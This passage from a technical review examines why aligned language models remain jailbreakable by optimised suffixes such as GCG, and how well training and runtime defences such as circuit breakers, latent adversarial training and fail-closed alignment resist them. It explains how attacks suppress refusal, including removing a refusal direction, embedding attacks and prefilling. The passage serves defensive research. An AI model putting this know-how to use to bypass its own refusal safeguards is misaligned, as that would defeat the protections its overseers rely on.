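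$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,n\,\overline{|w|}.$$

If 4,096 inputs each change by 0.01, all pushing the output the same way, and the mean absolute weight is 0.1, the output moves by 0.01 × 4,096 × 0.1, or about 4.1. With only 16 inputs, it would move by 0.016. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1, random changes to all 4,096 inputs typically move the output by about 0.06, which is why random noise does so little harm.

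Real networks are not linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by altering images with a single step along the signs of the gradient. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), the theory also explains why adversarial examples are so common, since they fill continuous regions rather than isolated pockets.

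A later test counts against the linear explanation. Many networks are built from linear pieces, each covering one region of possible inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that moving in the adversarial direction crosses more boundaries than moving in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The finding rules out exact linearity, but if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, the sum above would still be roughly right.

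Refusal looks fairly linear inside the model. In Llama-2 7B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token, and subtracting one direction from it stops most refusals. The input's effect along that direction looks much less linear. GCG has to check its gradient estimates by running the model, and in the prompt-injection tests on Qwen3-4B, those estimates guided the search no better than random proposals did. Near-linearity may therefore explain why a modest change inside the model is enough to stop refusal, but it explains less about how a string of tokens produces that change.

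### Patterns that predict but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the cause in the data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, even one a person wouldn't notice. For example, a faint texture might distinguish cats from dogs in thousands of photographs, and an attacker could give a cat the dog texture without visibly changing the animal. The paper calls patterns that can be altered this way non-robust features.

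To test this, they altered images until a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and only its non-robust features would match the label. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled images well. They also built a dataset containing only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced some resistance to attack. Changing the data alone changed the vulnerability, which is good evidence that network design is not the only cause.

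Other researchers dispute how widely this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general, reasoning that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use none of these features and instead exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

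If the feature account applies to refusal, the model has learned to refuse partly based on superficial patterns, which a suffix can imitate or disrupt. Models trained on similar data should learn similar patterns, so suffixes should often share a mechanism. In the BERT safety classifiers, separately optimised suffixes activated many of the same neurons, which fits this account well. Suffixes failed to transfer between Llama-2 7B and 13B, which looks more like blind spots in particular weights, though those suffixes were weak even on the models they were optimised for. Some suffixes may exploit shared patterns while others exploit blind spots in one model's weights.

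### Features that share dimensions

A network may also represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. The features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly changes the reading of others.

Suppose a stream with two dimensions has to represent three features, and training spaces their directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction then has a cosine of −0.5 with each of the other two. If the first feature represents refusal and is active at strength 1, activating the other two at strength 1 adds −0.5 each along the refusal direction. The total is zero, so the refusal signal disappears even though the refusal feature is still active. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps are much smaller, but many of them can add up, as the small changes do in the linear sum.

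Superposition would explain how a string with no clear topic could weaken refusal. The weakness would then come partly from the network's design, because features would need to overlap less in a wider residual stream. The evidence from chat models is only suggestive. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues removed seemed to concern punctuation or programming, but the features' labels were unreliable. A direct test would be to identify which features a successful suffix activates, calculate their combined overlap with the refusal direction, and check whether removing that overlap restores refusal.

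*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a different kind of entanglement in image classifiers, in which many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful objects, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. If refusal works similarly, training a model to ignore fragile cues could also make it worse at recognizing meaningful features of a request.

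### What changes when the input is text

All three theories come from settings where an attacker can change the input by tiny amounts. Text doesn't allow this, because replacing a token can change every number in its vector. The suffix is also plainly visible, and it counts as an adversarial example because it leaves the meaning of the request intact.

A suffix also gives the attacker new inputs to choose freely, whereas an image attack can make only small changes to existing pixels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ten added tokens can form about 10⁴⁵ different strings. The network has to process any of these strings, but its training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A chat model has to let text after a request influence its reply, because people often add instructions or corrections there.

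### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a theory of this weakness that is specific to chat models. They treat the input as a set of vectors that can change continuously, and ask whether some small change would move the model towards answering without altering its interpretation of the request as harmful. They call the direction of such a change a refusal-escape direction, defined as

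$$R(X)=P_{\perp H(X)}\big(J(X)^{\mathsf T}\,Y\big).$$

X is the input, and Y is a direction in the model's final internal state that points from refusal toward answering. The matrix J(X) contains the derivatives of that final state with respect to the input, so J(X)ᵀY shows which input changes would most increase the tendency to answer. H(X) contains the input directions that affect the perceived harmful meaning, and P removes them, leaving input changes that can alter the decision without altering that meaning.

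Suppose an input has only two numbers. Raising the first by one unit makes the request seem more harmful and lowers the tendency to answer by 4. Raising the second by one unit doesn't affect the meaning but increases the tendency to answer by 3. Then J(X)ᵀY is (−4, 3), and removing the first component leaves a refusal-escape direction of (0, 3). In an ideal model the second component would also be zero, because refusal would depend only on harmful meaning.

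Chen and colleagues prove that the direction is always an exact sum of contributions from five sources: normalisation, attention, feed-forward layers, residual connections and the final state. They identify three contributions that the network can't remove just by adjusting the part that produces them.

- Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so a change in one component affects all the others. This can mix the signal for harm with unrelated changes.
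- Residual connections add each layer's input to its output. The harm signal arrives by both routes, and the contribution disappears only if the two fit together in a particular way.
- At the final state, part of the direction from refusing to answering may have nothing to do with the harmful meaning that has reached that point.

Each contribution is zero throughout a region of harmful inputs only if an exact mathematical condition holds there. Otherwise, it is nonzero at nearly every input in the region, and the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel it while still handling harmless requests properly.

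This trade-off relies on a property of analytic functions, a class of smooth functions. If two analytic functions agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. For example, an analytic function that equals x² between 0 and 1 must also equal x² between 3 and 4. In the same way, exact cancellation on harmful inputs fixes what the layers do on nearby harmless inputs. If the layers must do something else to answer harmless requests well, no choice of weights can meet both requirements.

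### Are the assumptions plausible?

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for many current models within a region where no component switches abruptly. It is less obvious that H(X) exists in the form the theory requires. There must be a clean separation, at each input, between changes that affect harmful meaning and changes that don't. Zhao and colleagues found only a partial separation between harm and refusal, and they measured it using directions inside the network.

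Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the requirements for handling harmful and harmless requests always conflict. They also acknowledge that a practical defence may only need to make refusal-escape directions small, which limits the theorem more than its name suggests. The function 1/(1 + e^(−100x)), for example, is analytic, yet it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = −1 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1. In the same way, a model could almost cancel the unwanted effect on harmful inputs and behave quite differently on harmless ones. The theorem rules out one kind of perfect defence, but it doesn't establish how much less useful a good defence would make the model.

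The argument from smoothness applies to any smooth network that must meet exact and conflicting demands on two parts of a connected region, including a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Such classifiers can still be accurate, so the theorem alone can't explain why refusal fails so often.

### What the experiments on escape directions measured

Chen and colleagues applied the theory to Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five models and five attacks, including GCG, they collected 100 requests that the model refused without the attack but answered with it. They counted an attack as successful whenever their judge did not label the reply a refusal, so some of these replies may have contained nothing harmful.

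Calculating a refusal-escape direction requires the directions that carry harmful meaning. In their place, the researchers used the input direction to which the model's refusal was most sensitive when it processed the plain request. The refusal-escape direction is therefore zero for the plain request by construction. It became large when they inserted blank placeholder vectors where the attack would add tokens.

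This result follows largely from the set-up. The stand-in has no component at the added positions, so any influence those positions have on the reply counts as a way to escape refusal. Even a very robust model would show some influence of this kind if added text could affect its answers at all. The size of the effect could be informative, but only when compared with the effect of harmless additions.

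The team then moved gradually from each plain request to its successful attack and measured how much of the shift towards answering lay along the refusal-escape direction. The ratio stayed close to 1 across models and attacks. For GCG, this result was almost guaranteed, because a suffix leaves the request's own vectors unchanged, so all the movement happens at the added positions, where the stand-in for harmful meaning is zero. The ratio is more informative for TAP and ReNeLLM, which reword the request, because their changes could have overlapped with the stand-in.

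Among the five sources, the final state contributed most consistently to the shift. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have a side channel to the decision that bypasses harmful meaning. This result may also reflect their choice to represent harmful meaning by a single direction, since most of a vector with thousands of components could fall outside any one direction.

Along the gradual path, many readable attacks succeeded in the first half, while the points at which GCG succeeded were more scattered. Chen and colleagues suggest that GCG depends more on the complete string. Many attacks on the Qwen3 models succeeded within the first 5% of the path, compared with 20% to 60% for Llama and Gemma. But most points on the path don't correspond to any possible text, so an early success doesn't mean that a user could cause one by typing.

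None of these measurements shows that refusal-escape directions cause jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues say future work should compare successful attacks with failed ones and with harmless changes, and test whether suppressing the directions makes attacks fail.

### An impossibility argument about behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one, ignoring the network's internals. Safety training can make the badly behaved source less likely but leaves it with a nonzero probability. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough prompt can then make bad behaviour as likely as an attacker wants.

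The proof works like an update of beliefs. Suppose the badly behaved source starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and is twice as likely as the other source to produce each sentence of the prompt. The odds start at 1 to 999 and double with every sentence. After ten sentences they are 1,024 to 999, so the badly behaved source is slightly more likely than not. If its initial weight were 1,000 times smaller, reaching about the same odds would take only about ten more sentences.

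The theorem's main assumptions are that the model behaves like such a mixture and that an attacker can keep finding sentences that distinguish the two sources. Both seem more plausible for a persona that builds up over a long conversation than for a short string of gibberish, which neither source would be likely to write. The theorem applies to any network design, and its central problem is the remaining probability of bad behaviour, which depends on training. Chen and colleagues instead derive their limit from the parts of the network, but it concerns exact cancellation and doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed.

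### The case for training

Published safety data, such as Meta's for Llama 2, consist mostly of requests that people might type. Such data do little to train a model to refuse a harmful request followed by gibberish. Developers don't always publish their data, so it is unclear how often newer models are trained on optimised inputs.

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) reports that, in early work, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's error rate on adversarial images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by adding fresh adversarial examples throughout training. Near-linearity therefore did not prevent a large improvement. But the network still failed on more than one adversarial image in six, even though the task was very simple and it had trained on the same type of attack. Similar training for chat models has its own drawbacks.

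More recent evidence shows that the training method affects how refusal works inside a chat model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on ordinary demonstrations, on demonstrations that explained why a request was safe or harmful before answering or refusing, and with ORPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers. They then used patching to find the components with the largest effects on refusal.

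In Llama, the training method changed which components mattered most. After training on ordinary demonstrations, the strongest component was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 on a scale where 1 means patching fully reverses the model's preference between refusing and complying. After training with explanations, the strongest was a feed-forward layer that supported refusal, at +0.90. ORPO spread the effect over several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, ordinary demonstrations and ORPO both gave many components similar positive effects, between +0.24 and +0.47, while training with explanations made the effects more uneven. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated under every training method.

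The models also differed in how well they resisted attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Base model | Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Demonstrations | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With explanations | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% |
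| Gemma-2-9B | Demonstrations | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With explanations | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Demonstrations | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | With explanations | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% |

The two Gemma models with attack success rates of 44.2% and 3.4% have the same design and pretraining, so neither of these factors can explain the gap. In all three families, models trained with ORPO also refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on ordinary demonstrations, so ORPO's advantage was not just a greater readiness to refuse. These tests did not include GCG suffixes, however, and a model that resists readable attacks may still be vulnerable to optimised ones.

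The comparison does not fully isolate the training method. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, while the other methods used 20,000. The explanations also added text that the ordinary demonstrations lacked. The circuit results are less certain than the success rates, because the ranking of Gemma's components changed considerably when the team resampled the prompts (the correlation between rankings was 0.45 for demonstrations and 0.39 for ORPO). Repeating each method with different random seeds would show how much two circuits can differ by chance.

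Nguyen and colleagues attribute Qwen's consistent reliance on feed-forward layers to its architecture, but Qwen, Llama and Gemma also had different pretraining data, which could have produced the same pattern. The comparison distinguishes the effect of fine-tuning from that of everything before it, but can't show whether Qwen's pattern comes from its design or its pretraining.

The team also describes a three-way trade-off. No method produced a model that combined all three of refusal spread over many components, safety that could be strengthened without harming ability, and behaviour that could be corrected with small edits. The team observed this in nine fine-tuned models but did not prove that the goals conflict. How much strengthening refusal harmed ability also varied. When the team pushed the residual stream towards refusal, the Llama model trained on demonstrations fell from 35.5%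 to 16.5% on a set of MMLU questions, and a stronger push reduced its score to zero. The corresponding Gemma model stayed between 53% and 55%. If safety and usefulness must conflict, the extent seems to depend heavily on the model.

### How to tell design from training

Researchers could test the role of design by training small models from scratch on the same data, changing only the normalisation or the residual connections, and attacking each model with an equally thorough search. The theory of refusal-escape directions implies that these parts contribute to the weakness, so changing them should affect how easily attacks succeed. If all the designs were about equally vulnerable, training would be the more likely cause, unless the designs shared some other flaw.

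The reverse experiment would keep the design and pretraining fixed and add more and more optimised inputs to the safety data. If newly optimised suffixes eventually stopped working while the model still answered harmless requests, gaps in training would explain most of the problem. If the attacks' success rate levelled off well above zero, the cause could be a limit of the design or training that still covered too few kinds of attack.

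Researchers could also test behaviours unrelated to safety by searching for suffixes that make a model answer an English question in French or get simple arithmetic wrong. They could then compare how much searching these changes require with how much it takes to break refusal. If these behaviours broke as easily as refusal, the problem would not be specific to safety training. If refusal broke much more easily, the way developers teach it would be the more likely cause.

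## Can training make the refusal mechanism harder to bypass?

Better training might make gradient-based jailbreaks fail, since the way developers fine-tune a model affects how easily its refusals break. The most direct method is to run GCG during training and teach the model to refuse requests with the resulting suffixes attached. HarmBench used this method to produce R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with the ordinary Mistral 7B chat model. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests with R2D2 and on 88.7% with the ordinary model. But an attack that uses readable text still succeeded on 68.7% of requests with R2D2, and prefilling succeeded on 46.9%.

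R2D2 was also less useful. It scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, while the ordinary model scored 7.60. Part of that gap may exist because R2D2 went through only supervised fine-tuning. This kind of training also takes a lot of computation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that finding a single attack can take thousands of runs of the model.

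Newer methods skip the search through text and train on the model's internal activations instead. The strength of the evidence for these methods depends on the attack used to test them. A defended model may easily resist suffixes optimised on the original model. Resisting a new search run on the defended model is harder, and resisting an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is harder still.

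### Disrupting the states behind harmful answers

Zou, Phan and colleagues observe that refusal training leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so the model can still write such answers once an attack gets past the refusal. Their method, circuit breaking, tries to make those states unusable.

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. One set of examples contains harmful answers, usually without the requests that led to them, because a model that sees the request may enter a refusing state instead of the harmful one. The other set contains ordinary conversations and some refusals, which the training should leave unchanged. Writing h for the internal state on harmful text and g for the state on ordinary text, the loss is

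$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\big)+c_r\,\lVert g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}}\rVert_2 .$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training pushes it towards 0, where the new state is perpendicular to the old one. For example, if the old state was (3, 4), a new state of (4, −3) would bring the first term to zero. The second term penalises any change in the state on ordinary text. Its weight $c_r$ starts at zero and rises, while the first term's weight $c_s$ falls, until the two weights are equal at the end of training.

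This loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so a model that starts a harmful answer may produce nonsense. The method needs no examples of attacks. It assumes that a harmful answer passes through much the same internal states whichever attack caused it. This assumption seems to hold only within limits, because models trained on one category of harm were best protected against that category and similar ones.

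In the team's own tests, graded with the HarmBench classifier and checked by hand, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3 8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3, a much larger improvement than R2D2's training against GCG achieved on Mistral. MT-Bench scores barely changed (8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3). The main drawback was an increase in false refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

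In an independent test, Schwinn and Geisler (2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*) reached a 100% attack success rate against both released circuit-breaker models by altering embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its input tokens. Zou, Phan and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for the same type of attack.

An attack on embeddings can use vectors that match no token and adjust them in tiny steps, whereas an attack through text can only swap whole tokens. Nobody can type such vectors, so the attacker has to run the model on their own hardware, and someone who can do that could also edit the weights. Schwinn and Geisler therefore call this threat unrealistic for proprietary models and relevant mainly to open ones. They also reached 100% attack success on Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B without circuit breakers, so their result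 against circuit breakers doesn't show that this defence is worse than others or that a suffix would defeat it.

The embedding result does count against the larger claim that circuit breaking removes a model's ability to produce harmful output. The model kept that ability and some inputs could trigger it, though the result doesn't show whether text can. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators had already found hand-written jailbreaks that worked, but they give no success rate. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) treat the embedding result as part of the standard that any new defence based on internal representations has to meet.

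### Training under simulated damage

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) disturb the residual stream in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They do this because ordinary safety training covers only the internal states that its example prompts produce, and an attack can produce others.

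Each harmful request comes with a harmless reply y, such as a refusal, and a harmful reply ỹ. The training repeats two steps. It first looks for a small change δ to the residual stream h that makes the harmful reply likely, then updates the weights so that the harmless reply becomes likely despite that change:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid h+\delta),\qquad \min_\theta\,-\log p_\theta(y\mid h+\delta^*).$$

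The limit ε matters because a large enough change could replace the harmful request with a harmless one, which the model should not refuse. A separate set of ordinary prompts helps preserve the model's other behaviour. Because δ can take any direction, the training may prepare the model for attacks nobody has yet invented, but some of it may be wasted on changes that no text could cause.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction during training instead of searching for δ. Yu and colleagues chose this method because they found that different attacks affect the model in similar ways. For each of four kinds of attack, including GCG, they averaged how successful attacks shifted the residual stream in three models. In all but the earliest layers, the shifts pointed against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

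They then reran the successful attacks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average value for plain harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks failed, and the team saw no loss in the quality of the model's text. This is weaker evidence about the attacks than it appears, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it could therefore block an attack that had worked without suppressing it. Applying the same restoration to harmless prompts would show how much of the effect is forced refusal.

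To train the model, Yu and colleagues estimate the refusal direction afresh in each batch, from random samples of harmful and harmless instructions. On the harmful instructions, they replace each residual stream h with

$$h'=h-\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}h+\bar r_{\text{harmless}},$$

where the last term is the average component along the direction for harmless prompts. The model then trains to refuse from h′. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), a harmful request gives (5, 2), and harmless prompts average 1 along the direction. The model sees (1, 2) and has to learn to refuse on the strength of the second number. The team uses the harmless average because setting the component to zero had damaged the models' performance in early experiments.

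In their own tests on three models, Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT greatly improved robustness while preserving general abilities and using much less computation than earlier adversarial training. Coalson and Hong, who built a later defence, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. They tested DeepRefusal, a related 2025 method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions and also trains on replies with a harmful start.

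### Spreading refusal over more components

ReFAT trains a model to refuse without one particular signal. Another approach is to make refusal depend on many parts of the model, so that it still works if a few are disabled. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to attention heads.

Researchers scored each attention head by the size of its output along the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-scoring heads. Switching off 50 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3 8B turned refusals into detailed harmful answers. The eight highest-scoring heads also contributed less along the refusal direction under several jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests. The score ignores sign, so it also picks out heads that push against refusal.

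The training uses dropout, an old technique that makes networks less dependent on single units. On harmful requests, it switches off each head with a probability of 0.5 and doubles the output of the rest, so the expected total stays the same. A model that relied on one head to refuse would lose that head half the time. On ordinary requests, all the heads stay on. The loss has the same form as the one Qi and colleagues used to teach Llama-2 to recover from a harmful start, with a weight of 0.2 on harmful requests and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The model learns to reproduce its own earlier replies, which for harmful requests are normally refusals. The harmful set contains only 256 requests.

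Afterwards, the researchers had to switch off many more heads to get the same rate of harmful answers. The success rate of SI-GCG, a variant of GCG, fell from 80% to 0% on Llama-2 7B, from 74% to 0% on Llama-3 8B and from 75% to 8% on Qwen2 7B, with Llama Guard 3 as the final grader. An evolutionary attack still succeeded on 21% of requests with Qwen2, down from 100%. The side effects were small. Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, and the refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points on any model.

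These results are striking for such a small training set, but they all come from the developers. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new suffixes on the retrained models or reused suffixes from the originals. Their "Adaptive" attack takes its name from an earlier paper and was designed before this defence existed. They also compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models trained on the same 256 requests without dropout, which would show how much the dropout contributed.

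Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current models fails open, like an electric lock that releases the door when the power is cut. Their reason is that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, even though several directions affect it. To make refusal fail closed, their training tries to build a redundant series of refusal directions, any of which could keep the model refusing.

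It runs for ten rounds, each with the same steps:

- Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient-based search of Wollschläger and colleagues.
- Add it to the directions from earlier rounds, and remove all of them from the residual stream at every layer and token whenever the model reads a harmful prompt.
- Train the model to refuse in this damaged state, while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

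If $Q_k$ contains perpendicular unit vectors that span the first k directions, the removal is

$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^{\mathsf T}h,$$

and the loss adds the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};h')+\lambda\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

The first sum covers refusals of 5,000 harmful prompts, and the second covers answers to 4,700 harmless ones. The model can't reuse a direction that the training has removed, so it has to learn to refuse in another way. In Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round. When the training removed only the latest direction in each round, attacks on the finished model succeeded about five times as often. Removing the earlier directions as well therefore seems to help, beyond the effect of the extra training.

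### Results on the same models

Published GCG success rates for the undefended Llama-3 8B differ widely, as they do for Llama-2 7B, even when HarmBench's classifier is the grader. Zou, Phan and colleagues report 44.5% for Llama-3 8B, while Coalson and Hong report 17.5%, so the two papers' results for defences can't be compared directly.

Coalson and Hong tested several methods on the same five models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen2.5-14B) with the same grader. They ran new GCG searches directly against every defended model. The table gives the unweighted average over the five models. "Recovery training" in the table refers to Qi and colleagues' method. Embedding adversarial training is similar to latent adversarial training but perturbs the input vectors.

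| Training | GCG success | Success over six attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.2% | 28.4% | 7.6% | 6.6 |
| Recovery training | 17.3% | 11.1% | 41.2% | 4.9 |
| Embedding adversarial training | 6.0% | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0% | 2.1% | 38.8% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 3.2% | 40.4% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.7% | 1.6% | 20.4% | 6.3 |

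Every method made GCG less successful on average, but also made the models refuse more of the harmless XSTest prompts. With latent adversarial training, this increase varied widely between models. Llama-2 7B went from refusing 28% of these prompts to refusing 90%, while Qwen2.5-14B went from 6% to 14%. Some of Llama-2's robustness may therefore come from refusing anything suspicious. The methods did much less damage on plain instructions, and most of the defended models still answered over 90% of them.

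The difference in robustness between fail-closed alignment and latent adversarial training is too small to show which is more robust. Over the six attacks it was 0.44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.89. The two methods differ more clearly in usefulness, but that test favours fail-closed alignment because its training data included 200 XSTest prompts and the test used 50 others from the same collection. Coalson and Hong, who developed fail-closed alignment, also ran the whole comparison, so the figures for latent adversarial training come from the developers of a rival method, not from its own.

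Fail-closed alignment also required less compute than latent adversarial training. Each weight update took about two forward and two backward passes through the model, compared with eleven of each for latent adversarial training and one of each for ordinary fine-tuning.

Some attacks still succeeded against the fail-closed models. FlipAttack, which rearranges the wording of a request, succeeded on 21.5% of requests with Gemma 2 9B, while latent adversarial training reduced that rate to zero. With Llama-3 8B, prefilling succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, depending on the length of the prefilled text, while GCG succeeded on only 1.0%. Extra ways to refuse at the start of a reply evidently did little to protect this model once a reply had begun. With Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, prefilling succeeded on at most 5.5% of requests.

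Repeated attempts can also raise a low attack success rate. An attack that tries thousands of random variations of each request eventually succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama-2 7B, compared with an average of 1.0% for the six main attacks. The same attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the undefended model.

The ranking changed on Granite-4.1-8B, a model from 2026, where GCG's success rate fell from 70.0% to 10.0% after fail-closed alignment and to 4.0% after DeepRefusal. But the DeepRefusal version refused 62% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed version refused none. The GCG figures come from only 50 requests. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which they suggest may refuse through mechanisms that single directions don't capture.

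### Do the trained pathways fail independently?

Engineers add backups because several parts seldom fail at once. Suppose a model has four refusal pathways and a suffix disables each with a probability of 0.5. With $F_i$ for the failure of pathway i, the chance that all four fail is

$$P(\text{all fail})=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2)\,P(F_4\mid F_1,F_2,F_3).$$

If each of the four pathways fails half the time and the failures are independent, all four fail together about 6% of the time. Most of this gain disappears if the failures have a common cause. Suppose 40% of suffixes disable all four pathways at once, and the rest disable each pathway independently with a probability of one in six. Each pathway still fails half the time, but all four fail together about 40% of the time. If the pathways always failed together, that figure would be 50%, and the backups would add no protection.

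Even if the pathways failed independently, that would protect a model less against an attacker who searches for a suffix than against a suffix chosen at random. If each suffix has a 1 in 16 chance of disabling all four pathways, an attacker who tries 16 unrelated suffixes has a 64% chance of finding one that works. GCG examines far more candidates than that and keeps the best. To withstand it, a model needs pathways that are hard to disable together even when an attacker searches for a suffix that does so.

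A suffix could plausibly make all the refusal pathways fail together, for example by hijacking attention and cutting off the information about harm that they all depend on. Head dropout doesn't fully prepare a model for this, because it switches heads off independently. Eight important heads would all be off together in only 1 of 256 random draws, but a suffix can weaken all eight at once.

Coalson and Hong's experiments on Llama-3 8B show more clearly that the refusal directions are redundant than that they are independent. Adding one of the ten trained directions to harmless prompts brought compliance below 80% for five of the directions, and below 10% for three of those, so several directions can cause refusal by themselves. When they removed all ten from harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of the prompts, compared with 97% for the version trained with one direction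 removed at a time.

The 1% result means that the model can refuse without any of the ten directions, so it must also use some other mechanism. It doesn't show that each of the ten would protect the model if the other nine failed. The test was also easy, because the model had been trained under much the same condition. A harder test was to search the finished model for a new refusal direction and remove it. Harmful answers then rose to 17.0%, compared with 93.0% for the original model, so refusal still depended partly on one direction, though far less than before.

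The directions' activity under attack is more direct evidence about whether they fail together. Only the first five of the ten were noticeably active on harmful prompts. GCG weakened all five by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remain active enough to enforce refusal. That may be right, but all five weakened under every attack, as they would if the weakening had a common cause. The model seems to have withstood GCG because the drop was small, and there is no sign in these figures that some pathways held while others failed.

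These figures are also averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether the pathways failed together on any one prompt. To test independence, researchers would have to record which pathways failed under each attack and compare the rate of joint failure with the product of the separate rates. GCG succeeded on only about two of 200 requests with this model, so the test would need many more attacks. It would also need attacks designed with knowledge of the pathways, which Coalson and Hong did not try.

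One result in their comparison suggests that a model can resist GCG without this kind of redundancy. After latent adversarial training, Llama-3 8B still gave harmful answers to 51.5% of requests when a single refusal direction was removed, yet GCG succeeded on only 4.5%. The model still depended heavily on one direction, but the search seldom found a suffix that exploited it.

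## Can a defence detect or undo the attack while the model runs?

Training a model to resist attacks changes its weights and often makes it refuse more harmless requests. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and add a defence that works while the model processes a prompt. Some defences flag a suspected attack so that the operator can block the reply or examine it more closely. Others change the model's internal values to weaken the suffix's effect.

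### Filters that read only the text

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, and a perplexity filter relies on this. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text of n tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(w_k\mid w_{<k})\Big).$$

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. For example, if the model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 1/20 and each token of an attack suffix a probability of 1/5,000, the sentence has a perplexity of 20 and the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000.

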